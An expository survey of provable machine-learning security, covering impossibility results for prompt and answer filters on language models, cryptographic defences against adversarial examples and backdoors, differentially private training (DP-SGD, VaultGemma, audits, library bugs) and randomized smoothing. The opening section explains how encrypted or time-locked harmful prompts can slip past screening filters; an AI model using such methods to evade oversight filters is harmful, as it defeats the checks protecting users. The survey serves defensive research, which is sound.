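Companies that deploy language models often use a smaller model to screen prompts for harmful requests. The smaller model may miss a request that the larger model can interpret, such as one written in a code that only the larger model can decipher. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

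Their main result uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts take about as long to write as the innocent ones.

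Other results rely on a different assumption or apply to a filter placed after the model. The one-way functions in the second row are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter checks | Assumption | What exists | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles | A model and a source of harmful prompts | All that are significantly faster than the model |
| Prompts | One-way functions | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient filters |
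| Prompts | Public-key encryption | A model with a public key known to the attacker and the filter | All efficient filters |
| Prompts and answers | Time-lock puzzles | For every model, a similarly fast model and a standard of harm that its answers violate | All efficient filters, even if slower than the model |

In the last case, the filter can't distinguish the harmful answers from those of the original model. The theorem applies to a specially chosen model and standard of harm, so it doesn't show that filters will fail to recognise instructions for making a bomb.

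Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no filtering method works for every possible model. The theorems leave open whether a filter can protect a particular model whose developer is honest, and the main one doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would defeat the purpose, because it could replace the model and would itself need to be made safe. They concede that the model in their main proof may behave in contrived ways, but point out that contrived attacks have become real before. In 2016, thieves used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

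### Defences built on hardness

Defenders can use computational hardness as well. Adversarial examples may be unavoidable for many classifiers, but an attacker still has to find them. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) built a classifier whose partly secret design makes these examples difficult to find.

Their system trains many classifiers, each of which sorts the classes into two random groups. One might learn to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, while another separates cats and dogs from cars and trucks. Each class has its own pattern of correct answers, and the system chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the classifiers' answers. If none is close enough, it refuses to classify the input. With 100 classifiers, two patterns differ in about 50 places. If the system accepts at most 10 errors, an attacker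 has to change at least 30 answers without knowing the groups.

Shi and colleagues proved a reduction: anyone who could fool the whole system could also fool a single random classifier of this kind almost every time, without querying it. They assumed that nobody can do this and tested the assumption with two known attacks on small photographs. Those tests are much weaker evidence than centuries of failed attempts to factor large numbers. The proof also covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance. It doesn't cover attacks that base each query on earlier answers, some of which use more than 10,000 queries.

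In 2020, Garg, Jha and colleagues used a standard cryptographic assumption to construct a learning task and a classifier for which small harmful changes exist, but no efficient attacker can find them without breaking the cryptography. Like the theorems about attackers, their theorem shows that such a task exists, but not that recognising photographs or text is one.

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that clients could demand proof that the company had trained the model correctly. The random numbers used in training would have to come from a source that the company doesn't control, and producing the proof would take much more computing than the training itself. Clients could also add random noise to each input before classifying it, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to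 survive it.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that querying a model in certain ways can remove some backdoors if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer for input x is 7x modulo 100, but the model's users don't know the number 7. The model is right on 99% of inputs, and a backdoor makes it wrong at x = 20. A client who wants the answer for 20 picks a random number, say 33, and asks the model about 20 + 33 = 53 and about 33. The model returns 71 and 31, and the client subtracts to get the correct answer, 40.

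Each query on its own is a completely random number, so it has only a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, wherever the attacker put the backdoor. The client gets the correct result at least 98% of the time and can repeat the process and take the most common answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended the idea to rules that are only approximately linear and to some more complicated ones. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but the correct answers must follow such a rule, which nobody has shown for photographs or ordinary text.

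## Differential privacy in training

Differential privacy's guarantee holds however much computing power an attacker has, unlike most guarantees in cryptography. The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form now in use.

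DP-SGD limits each example's effect on every step of training. Training a model normally and then adding noise to its parameters would be simpler, but nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the finished parameters, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model.

### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose there are N training examples and the trainer wants groups of about L. Each step then goes as follows:

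1. Include each example in the group with probability q = L/N, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of each example in the group.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g_i with g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divide by L.
5. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.
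6. Record the privacy loss of the step.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4), and noise with σ = 4 would swamp it. In a group of thousands of examples, the gradients add up while the noise stays the same size, so the model can still learn what many examples have in common.

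People who clip gradients only to keep training stable usually clip the average, which would not be enough here because one enormous gradient could still determine the average's direction. A low clipping threshold C distorts the gradients, while a high one requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little. For a particular output o, the privacy loss is

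c(o) = ln( P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o] )

where D and D′ differ in one example. The loss is random because the noise is. In some steps the output makes it look more likely that the example was in the data, and in others less likely. Adding up the worst case for every step therefore greatly overstates the total.

Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant instead tracks α(λ) = ln E[e^{λc}] for a range of values of λ. These quantities can simply be added over all the steps, and the total gives a valid guarantee for any ε, with

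δ = min_λ exp(α(λ) − λε)

Suppose each step uses 1% of the data, σ = 4 and training lasts 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data. Leaving out smaller terms, α(λ) for one step is at most q²λ(λ+1)/((1−q)σ²), which comes to about 0.063·λ(λ+1) over the whole run. For δ = 10⁻⁵, ε must be at least 0.063(λ+1) + 11.5/λ. This is smallest at λ ≈ 13, where ε ≈ 1.8. Computing α numerically instead of using the formula lowers ε to 1.26.

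The best earlier general theorem gave ε = 9.34 for the same algorithm with the same noise, so the improvement came entirely from better mathematics. Training for four times as long raises the new figure only to 2.55, because the random losses partly cancel and ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes several later accountants, including some based on other definitions of privacy that make losses easier to add up.

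Extra training runs also add to the privacy loss. Someone who tries ten settings and releases the best model has used the data ten times, although some accounting methods give a smaller total than the sum of all ten losses.

On handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without differential privacy. Accuracy fell further on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, from about 80% for the same design without differential privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2.

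### What ε allows an attacker

The definition of differential privacy translates directly into limits on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would say that a certain example was in the training data. If the example was there, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate (FPR). So

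TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The same inequality applies to the models for which the attacker says "not a member", and this gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. Ignoring δ, the two together allow an attacker to find at most these shares of the members:

| ε | With 1% false positives | With 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
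| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker does little better than guessing. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows almost perfect detection.

The training method may allow much less leakage than its ε suggests. If all the privacy loss came from adding Gaussian noise once, with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible attack would identify only about a quarter of the members at a 1% false positive rate. The loss would approach 8 only in very rare cases. A single pair of ε and δ doesn't show this, which is a good reason to publish the noise level and the number of steps as well.

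These limits hold even if the attacker knows the training method, has the model's parameters and chose every other training example.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

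Training from scratch with differential privacy matters because many developers apply it only when they fine-tune an existing model. This protects the new data, but not the personal details that the model memorised from its original training data.

Training must add noise to the gradient for every parameter, so a large model needs very large groups of examples. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61C in each of a billion entries, so the noise vector's length was about 19,000C. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000C. Google trained the model on groups of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps, using 2,048 chips. Its researchers found that, for a given amount of computing, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger groups than training without privacy.

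The resulting model is far behind its contemporaries. Gemma 3 1B is an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's quality as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, though the older model is clearly better on HellaSwag. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

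The team tested for memorisation by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library used to train it, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters under differential privacy, but gives VaultGemma as its example of training from scratch. Sinha (2026) gave the same example in a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

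### Secrets that occur more than once

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence, but a person's secret can appear in several. Google's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. For seven copies of a sequence, the general rule gives ε = 14, which by itself guarantees almost no privacy. A long document may also span several sequences, and a person's phone number may appear in documents that other people wrote.

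In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where it is clear which data belong to whom. This is easy to determine for a keyboard app but may be impossible for text from the web.

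In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and then prompted the models with the text that came before each one. Without protection, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B completed 16% of the secrets that appeared five times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. VaultGemma, also fine-tuned without protection, completed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times, because its private pretraining does not protect data added later.

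Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed the leak in LLaMA, which completed most of the secrets only at 50 repetitions, but in Gemma 3 it raised the share of secrets leaked at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models completed a secret in 9,600 attempts. The proven guarantee is too weak to explain this result for the most repeated secrets, because ε = 5 applies to a single training example. For a secret with 50 copies, the general rule for groups of examples gives ε = 250.

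Part of the explanation may be that the private models learned less of everything. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with noise, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, about the level of random guessing among the three possible answers. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for all the training methods, so the private models may have needed different settings. They also tried only two ways of generating text, with up to ten attempts per secret, so a more persistent attacker might recover something.

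### Facts about groups

Some inferences about people remain possible however small ε is. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its records and the model learns that patients who take a certain drug usually gain weight. An insurer who knows that Alice takes the drug can infer that she has probably gained weight, even if she has never been to that hospital. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the model would have learned the same thing without any one patient's record.

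Differential privacy deliberately allows a model to learn about groups, since a model that could not would be useless. But whether it protects a fact depends on how many units of data support the fact, not on whether the fact is private. A rumour about Alice that appears in a thousand posts counts as general knowledge, like the capital of France.

### Shuffled data

The privacy accounting described above assumes that DP-SGD forms each group by Poisson sampling, which includes each example independently at random. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into groups of equal size, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues did this too, and acknowledged that they assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier.

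The difference affects what an attacker can be sure of. If each group contains 1% of the data, shuffling puts Alice's example in exactly one of the 100 groups in each pass. With Poisson sampling, her example may appear in more than one group, and about 37% of the time it appears in none, so an attacker who finds no sign of it in a pass can't conclude that it is absent from the data. The proof depends on this uncertainty, which shuffling removes. A published ε calculated for Poisson sampling therefore doesn't apply to a model trained on shuffled data.

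Google began VaultGemma's development with ordinary batches of equal size, then switched to a method that Chua and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method selects each example for a batch independently at random, pads batches that are too small with blank examples and trims those that are too large. The privacy accounting allows for the trimming. Blanks made up less than 2% of the data processed, so the padding added very little computation at this scale.

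### Attackers who see every step

The proof also holds against an attacker who sees the model's parameters after every step. Such an attacker is realistic in federated learning, because the server sends the current model to clients in every round. But most attackers of a released model have only the final version, and many can only query it.

The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes a powerful attacker who sees the intermediate versions of the model. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) measured leakage to several kinds of attackers and found that the analysis is tight for the attacker it assumes, so better accounting alone cannot lower ε much further. Leakage to an attacker who sees less is probably below the bound. However, proving a smaller ε would require assuming a weaker attacker, and the guarantee would no longer apply if someone obtained the intermediate versions.

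### Auditing with one training run

A proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower limit, by attacking the model and seeing how well the attack works. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

If an attack finds 20% of the members with 1% false positives, ε must be at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0, ignoring statistical error. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake.

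The usual way to measure these rates is to train hundreds of models with and without a certain example, which is far too expensive for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) found a way to audit a single training run in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*:

1. The auditor chooses many test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
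2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have learned from it.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin flips.

If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess about whether a canary was in the training data is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε ≈ 1.1 this is 3/4, the same as for someone inferring a committee member's true vote from the randomly flipped one. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than if each guess were independently right with this probability. An audit can therefore use one training run with many canaries instead of many runs with one canary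 each.

If an auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, they can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6, because a smaller ε would make that many correct guesses unlikely.

Steinke and colleagues ran a one-run audit on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4 and found that ε was at least 1.8. The auditor saw every step of training, so hidden intermediate models can't explain the gap between the two bounds. The audit probably missed some of the leakage, since the earlier study found the proof tight for an attacker with this access.

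### What one run can miss

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) work out exactly when a one-run audit underestimates privacy loss. They illustrate the three causes with simple algorithms that have no privacy (no finite ε is large enough) but appear almost perfectly private in such an audit.

The first algorithm publishes the record of one randomly chosen person. The auditor knows for certain that this record was included, but one correct guess could easily be luck. For a statistically convincing result, the auditor must also guess about many other people, and the output contains no information about most of them.

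The second publishes the entire dataset with a small probability, and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, an auditor who sees a single run will be right only 50.5% of the time on average.

The third takes one bit from each person and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows everyone else's bit can work out the last one. But the auditor chooses all the bits by coin flips and must guess them without looking, so the published result doesn't help if there are more than two people.

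Keinan and colleagues call the last problem interference and found it to be the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD. Each training step sums the gradients of many canaries, and each gradient acts as noise that hides the others. The definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows all the other examples and can subtract their effects. Keinan and colleagues propose ways to reduce the interference, including an adaptive version of the audit.

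An auditor may also have too little data about the population. Most membership attacks use reference examples to learn what a model looks like when it has not trained on the target, and they use about as many examples as the model's training set contains. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that this can be far too few. Suppose an algorithm publishes the average of n people's measurements, plus noise ρ times as large as the natural variation between people. In some cases, an attacker needs on the order of n + n²ρ² reference examples to do noticeably better than guessing. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million. If the attacker already knows how the measurements vary and correlate, about a hundred can be enough.

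The theorem is about averages and doesn't show that neural networks behave the same way. But it shows that an attack may fail because the attacker knows too little. An audit that finds little leakage today could give a different result if someone with much more data ran it.

Membership audits also do not identify which secrets a model will reveal. In Noor and colleagues' experiments without noise, a recent membership test barely beat chance at predicting which of the planted addresses and numbers the models would complete. A simpler measure, based on how well the model predicted each secret, did somewhat better. Trying to extract phone numbers from a model is therefore a better way to check whether it will recite them.

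### Bugs in privacy software

Even a correct privacy proof doesn't apply to software that differs from the algorithm. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and reports 13 violations.

The method inspects the program's internal values instead of attacking its output. It runs the program on one dataset and records every noisy value produced. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, but replaces each new noisy value with the recorded one. Private data should affect the rest of the program only through the noisy values, so everything else should happen exactly as before. The data going into each noise step may differ, but only by up to the amount declared in the program.

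In one example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds enough noise for a number that one person can change by 1. The replay shows that one person can change the doubled count by 2, so the program adds half the noise it should.

Several real mistakes were about as simple. One library clipped extreme values and then computed its result from the original data. Another added no noise under certain settings. A third ran two private calculations on the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one. One other mistake made the reported privacy loss too high instead of too low.

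Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, scales each training step by an amount that depends on the exact number of training examples. If the privacy guarantee is about adding or removing one example, that number is private, so the scaling leaks information about it. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in JAX-Privacy, the library that Google used for VaultGemma. This is only weak evidence that the library is correct, because their tests can only find mistakes that the chosen datasets trigger. The team also stopped testing each program after finding one bug, so the faulty programs may contain more.

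## From private databases to certified predictions: randomized smoothing

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what an algorithm releases. A defence against adversarial examples needs a similar limit on how much a small change to an input can change a model's prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses differential privacy to get this limit by treating a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise each time the model classifies an image, which protects the prediction but does not make the training data private.

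PixelDP produces a certified radius, a distance within which changes to the input provably cannot alter the prediction. Most earlier defences had no such proof.

### From privacy to a margin

PixelDP compares two images x and x′ that are at most a distance L apart, instead of two datasets that differ in one record. The distance is usually measured with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour pixel has three values, each between 0 and 1.

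Let A_k(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that the noisy model gives class k. The model averages the scores over many draws of the noise and picks the class with the highest average, E[A_k(x)]. If the noisy scores satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for images within distance L, then

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ

This holds because the average of such a score equals the integral of P[A_k(x) > t] from t = 0 to 1, and differential privacy bounds each of these probabilities.

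The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped. If class a is in the lead, an attacker can therefore push its average no lower than (E[A_a(x)] − δ)/e^ε, and can raise a rival class b no higher than e^ε · E[A_b(x)] + δ. The prediction cannot change if the first number is greater than the second, which means that

E[A_a(x)] > e^{2ε} · E[A_b(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

With δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, as in the committee vote with random flips, the leading class must score more than nine times as much as any rival. Lowering ε to 0.5 reduces this factor to about 2.7, but halving ε requires twice the noise, and noisier images are harder to classify. A positive δ increases the required margin but doesn't add any chance that the certificate is wrong.

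Computations on a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee unless they use the original data again. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore add the noise early and leave the rest of the network unchanged. For ImageNet, they put a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large existing classifier. The combination classified 60% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.1, a measure called certified accuracy. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

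### The tight bound

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise but replaced the privacy argument with a more exact one. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. If it chooses the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

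R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With the same noise and probabilities, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of only about 0.2, even with the best choice of ε and δ.

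The proof considers the worst case for the defender. Suppose there are two classes and the original classifier returns "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies of an image. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, implies that the most fragile classifier fitting that description divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, which is 0.64 for a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attacker moves the image by less than that, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the "cat" side. Any other classifier with the same 90% would still return "cat" for at least as many of them.

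The bound is also tight. For any change longer than R, some classifier consistent with the measured probabilities gives a different answer, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network.

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that the improved formula can also be derived from differential privacy. They used f-DP, a later definition that describes privacy by the errors an observer must make when guessing which of two inputs an algorithm received. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that another version, Rényi differential privacy, is formally equivalent to a definition of robustness for randomised classifiers.

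### Estimating the radius

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the likely winner.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many fall into that class.
3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. Set p_B to 1 − p_A and compute the radius, or abstain if the lower limit for p_A is not above one half.

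If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. If only 100 copies are used and 90 agree, the radius is below 0.4. Even if all 100,000 agree, the procedure cannot certify a radius larger than 3.8σ.

On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. An attacker can often make the classifier abstain by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the two leading classes nearly tie, but the classifier very rarely gives a wrong answer there.

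*LipNeXt* (2026) presents a rival method whose certificates do not depend on chance. It considers even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unsuitable for security-critical uses, and notes that each smoothing certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. The failure rate seems a less serious problem than the computation. An attacker who can try thousands of images might profit from a failure rate of 0.1%, but the operator can lower it with little effect on the radius. In the example with 90,000 votes, cutting the allowed failure rate to one in a billion reduces the radius from 0.632 to about 0.625.

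The computation required may be falling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying predictions almost ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network.

### Progress on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues reported these results in 2019. For each radius they chose the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy:

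| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

They had to train the original classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary classifier recognises little under that much noise. Later systems remove most of the noise before classifying the image. The certificate remains valid, since a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%.

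Denoising introduces errors, so the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes these errors especially likely to mislead the classifier, then train it on the resulting images. They claim the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet for the ℓ2 norm.

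Another improvement is to choose the noise level, σ, separately for each image. Larger radii call for more noise, but the best level varies from image to image. Choosing σ based on the image would invalidate the usual proof, because an attacker's change to the image might also change σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to classify the image. The first has its own certified radius, within which its choice of σ cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two classifiers' failure probabilities add up. The paper reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. In its tests on small photographs, the extra classifier increased the computation per prediction by about 60%.

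### Small changes to every pixel

Many attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The natural measure for them is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. If an image has d values and each changes by at most r, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore gives an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d.

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072, so a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by 0.0115, or about three of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and the same radius allows less than half a step. Values in an ordinary image file can only change by whole steps, so the ImageNet certificate doesn't cover any attack that changes every value.

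Other kinds of noise cannot solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that any noise distribution that certifies an ℓ∞ radius for all classifiers must have variance that grows in proportion to the dimension d in 99% of the pixels. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly showed that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d when the noise is independent in each pixel. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, adapted lower bounds from differential privacy and found that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice for both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

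These results leave open methods that use some knowledge of the particular classifier, since they require the noise to work for every classifier.

It is less clear whether the ℓ2 radius also shrinks as images grow. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that it does, citing an upper limit on the radius that contains the factor 5/√d. But the formula multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so √d cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ at any resolution. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can even tolerate a larger σ, because many neighbouring pixels show the same object.

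### Noise in several steps

Differential privacy has rules for adding up the losses from several computations on the same data. Lyu and colleagues used them to certify a classifier that looks at a noisy image, decides what to do next and then looks again. If step i adds noise σ_i, the certified radius is the same as for a single step with noise

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

Two steps with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.577 are equivalent to one step with σ = 0.5. The second step can depend on the result of the first without reducing the radius.

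Their system uses the first look to produce a mask that darkens the irrelevant parts of the image. The second look then needs less noise against an ℓ∞ attacker, because the mask removes the attacker's changes to those pixels. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels, the largest possible change is half as large in the ℓ2 norm, and noise of 0.289 gives the same protection as 0.577 would without the mask. Masking doesn't help against an ℓ2 attacker, who could put the whole change into the remaining pixels.

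Ordinary accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points on tests that Lyu and colleagues designed to reward this kind of adaptation. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 1.6 points, perhaps because most of its photographs contain less to mask or because the masks are less accurate.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, extended the idea to a diffusion model that starts from pure noise and builds up a picture in 20 steps. Each step can use a little information from the original image, which adds to the privacy loss. A privacy filter cuts off access to the image before the total loss exceeds a limit fixed in advance. With σ = 2, a version that takes a vote among five pictures certified 32.0% of the 250 test images, compared with 26.8% for the method of Carlini and Tramèr, a difference of 13 images. With σ = 1 it did slightly worse, 60.4%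 compared with 62.0%. The test counted any correct certificate, however small its radius, so these figures are not comparable with the 49% and 71% at radius 0.5.

### Rotations and stickers

Two neighbouring databases may differ in everything about one person, and that information is often what people want to protect. The ball around an image, by contrast, is used mostly because it is mathematically convenient, and many harmless-looking changes to the image fall outside it.

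If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the left turns a column of 224 pixels from black to white. The ℓ2 distance is √(224 × 3) ≈ 26, about 40 times the certified radius in the earlier example. Small rotations have a similar effect wherever there are sharp edges. The certificate doesn't cover stickers either, since turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7, which already exceeds that radius.

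When the distance is large, the certificate no longer rules out a successful attack, but an attack may still fail. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that some attacks do not fit any norm, and limited their claims to those that do.

Within its ball, though, the certificate is unusually strong, because it holds however the attacker finds the change and whatever they know about the model and the defence. It also works for a user who never sees the original image. If the classifier certifies a received image with radius 0.64, and the attacker altered the original by less than that, the original would have had the same label. That label may still be wrong, because smoothing only guarantees that it doesn't change.

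### Smoothing text

Adding Gaussian noise to a sentence makes no sense, so methods for text randomly change or hide words instead. They define the attacker's limit as a number or type of edits, much as PixelDP can define it as a number of altered pixels.

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues certified text classifiers by hiding randomly chosen words. Suppose a review has 100 words, and the system classifies it many times, each time using a random 10 of them. If an attacker replaces two words, a random selection misses both with probability (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 81%, so the attacker can influence at most about 19% of the votes. If the system chose "positive" 75% of the time before the attack, it will still do so at least about 56% of the time. With three replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to about 48%, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate fails. The method also needs a classifier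 that can judge a review from a tenth of its words.

This certificate covers replacing words with any other words, but not inserting or deleting words, which changes their number or positions. In 2020, Ye, Gong and Liu introduced SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms. Its guarantee is narrower because it assumes that the attacker also chooses replacements from fixed lists of synonyms.

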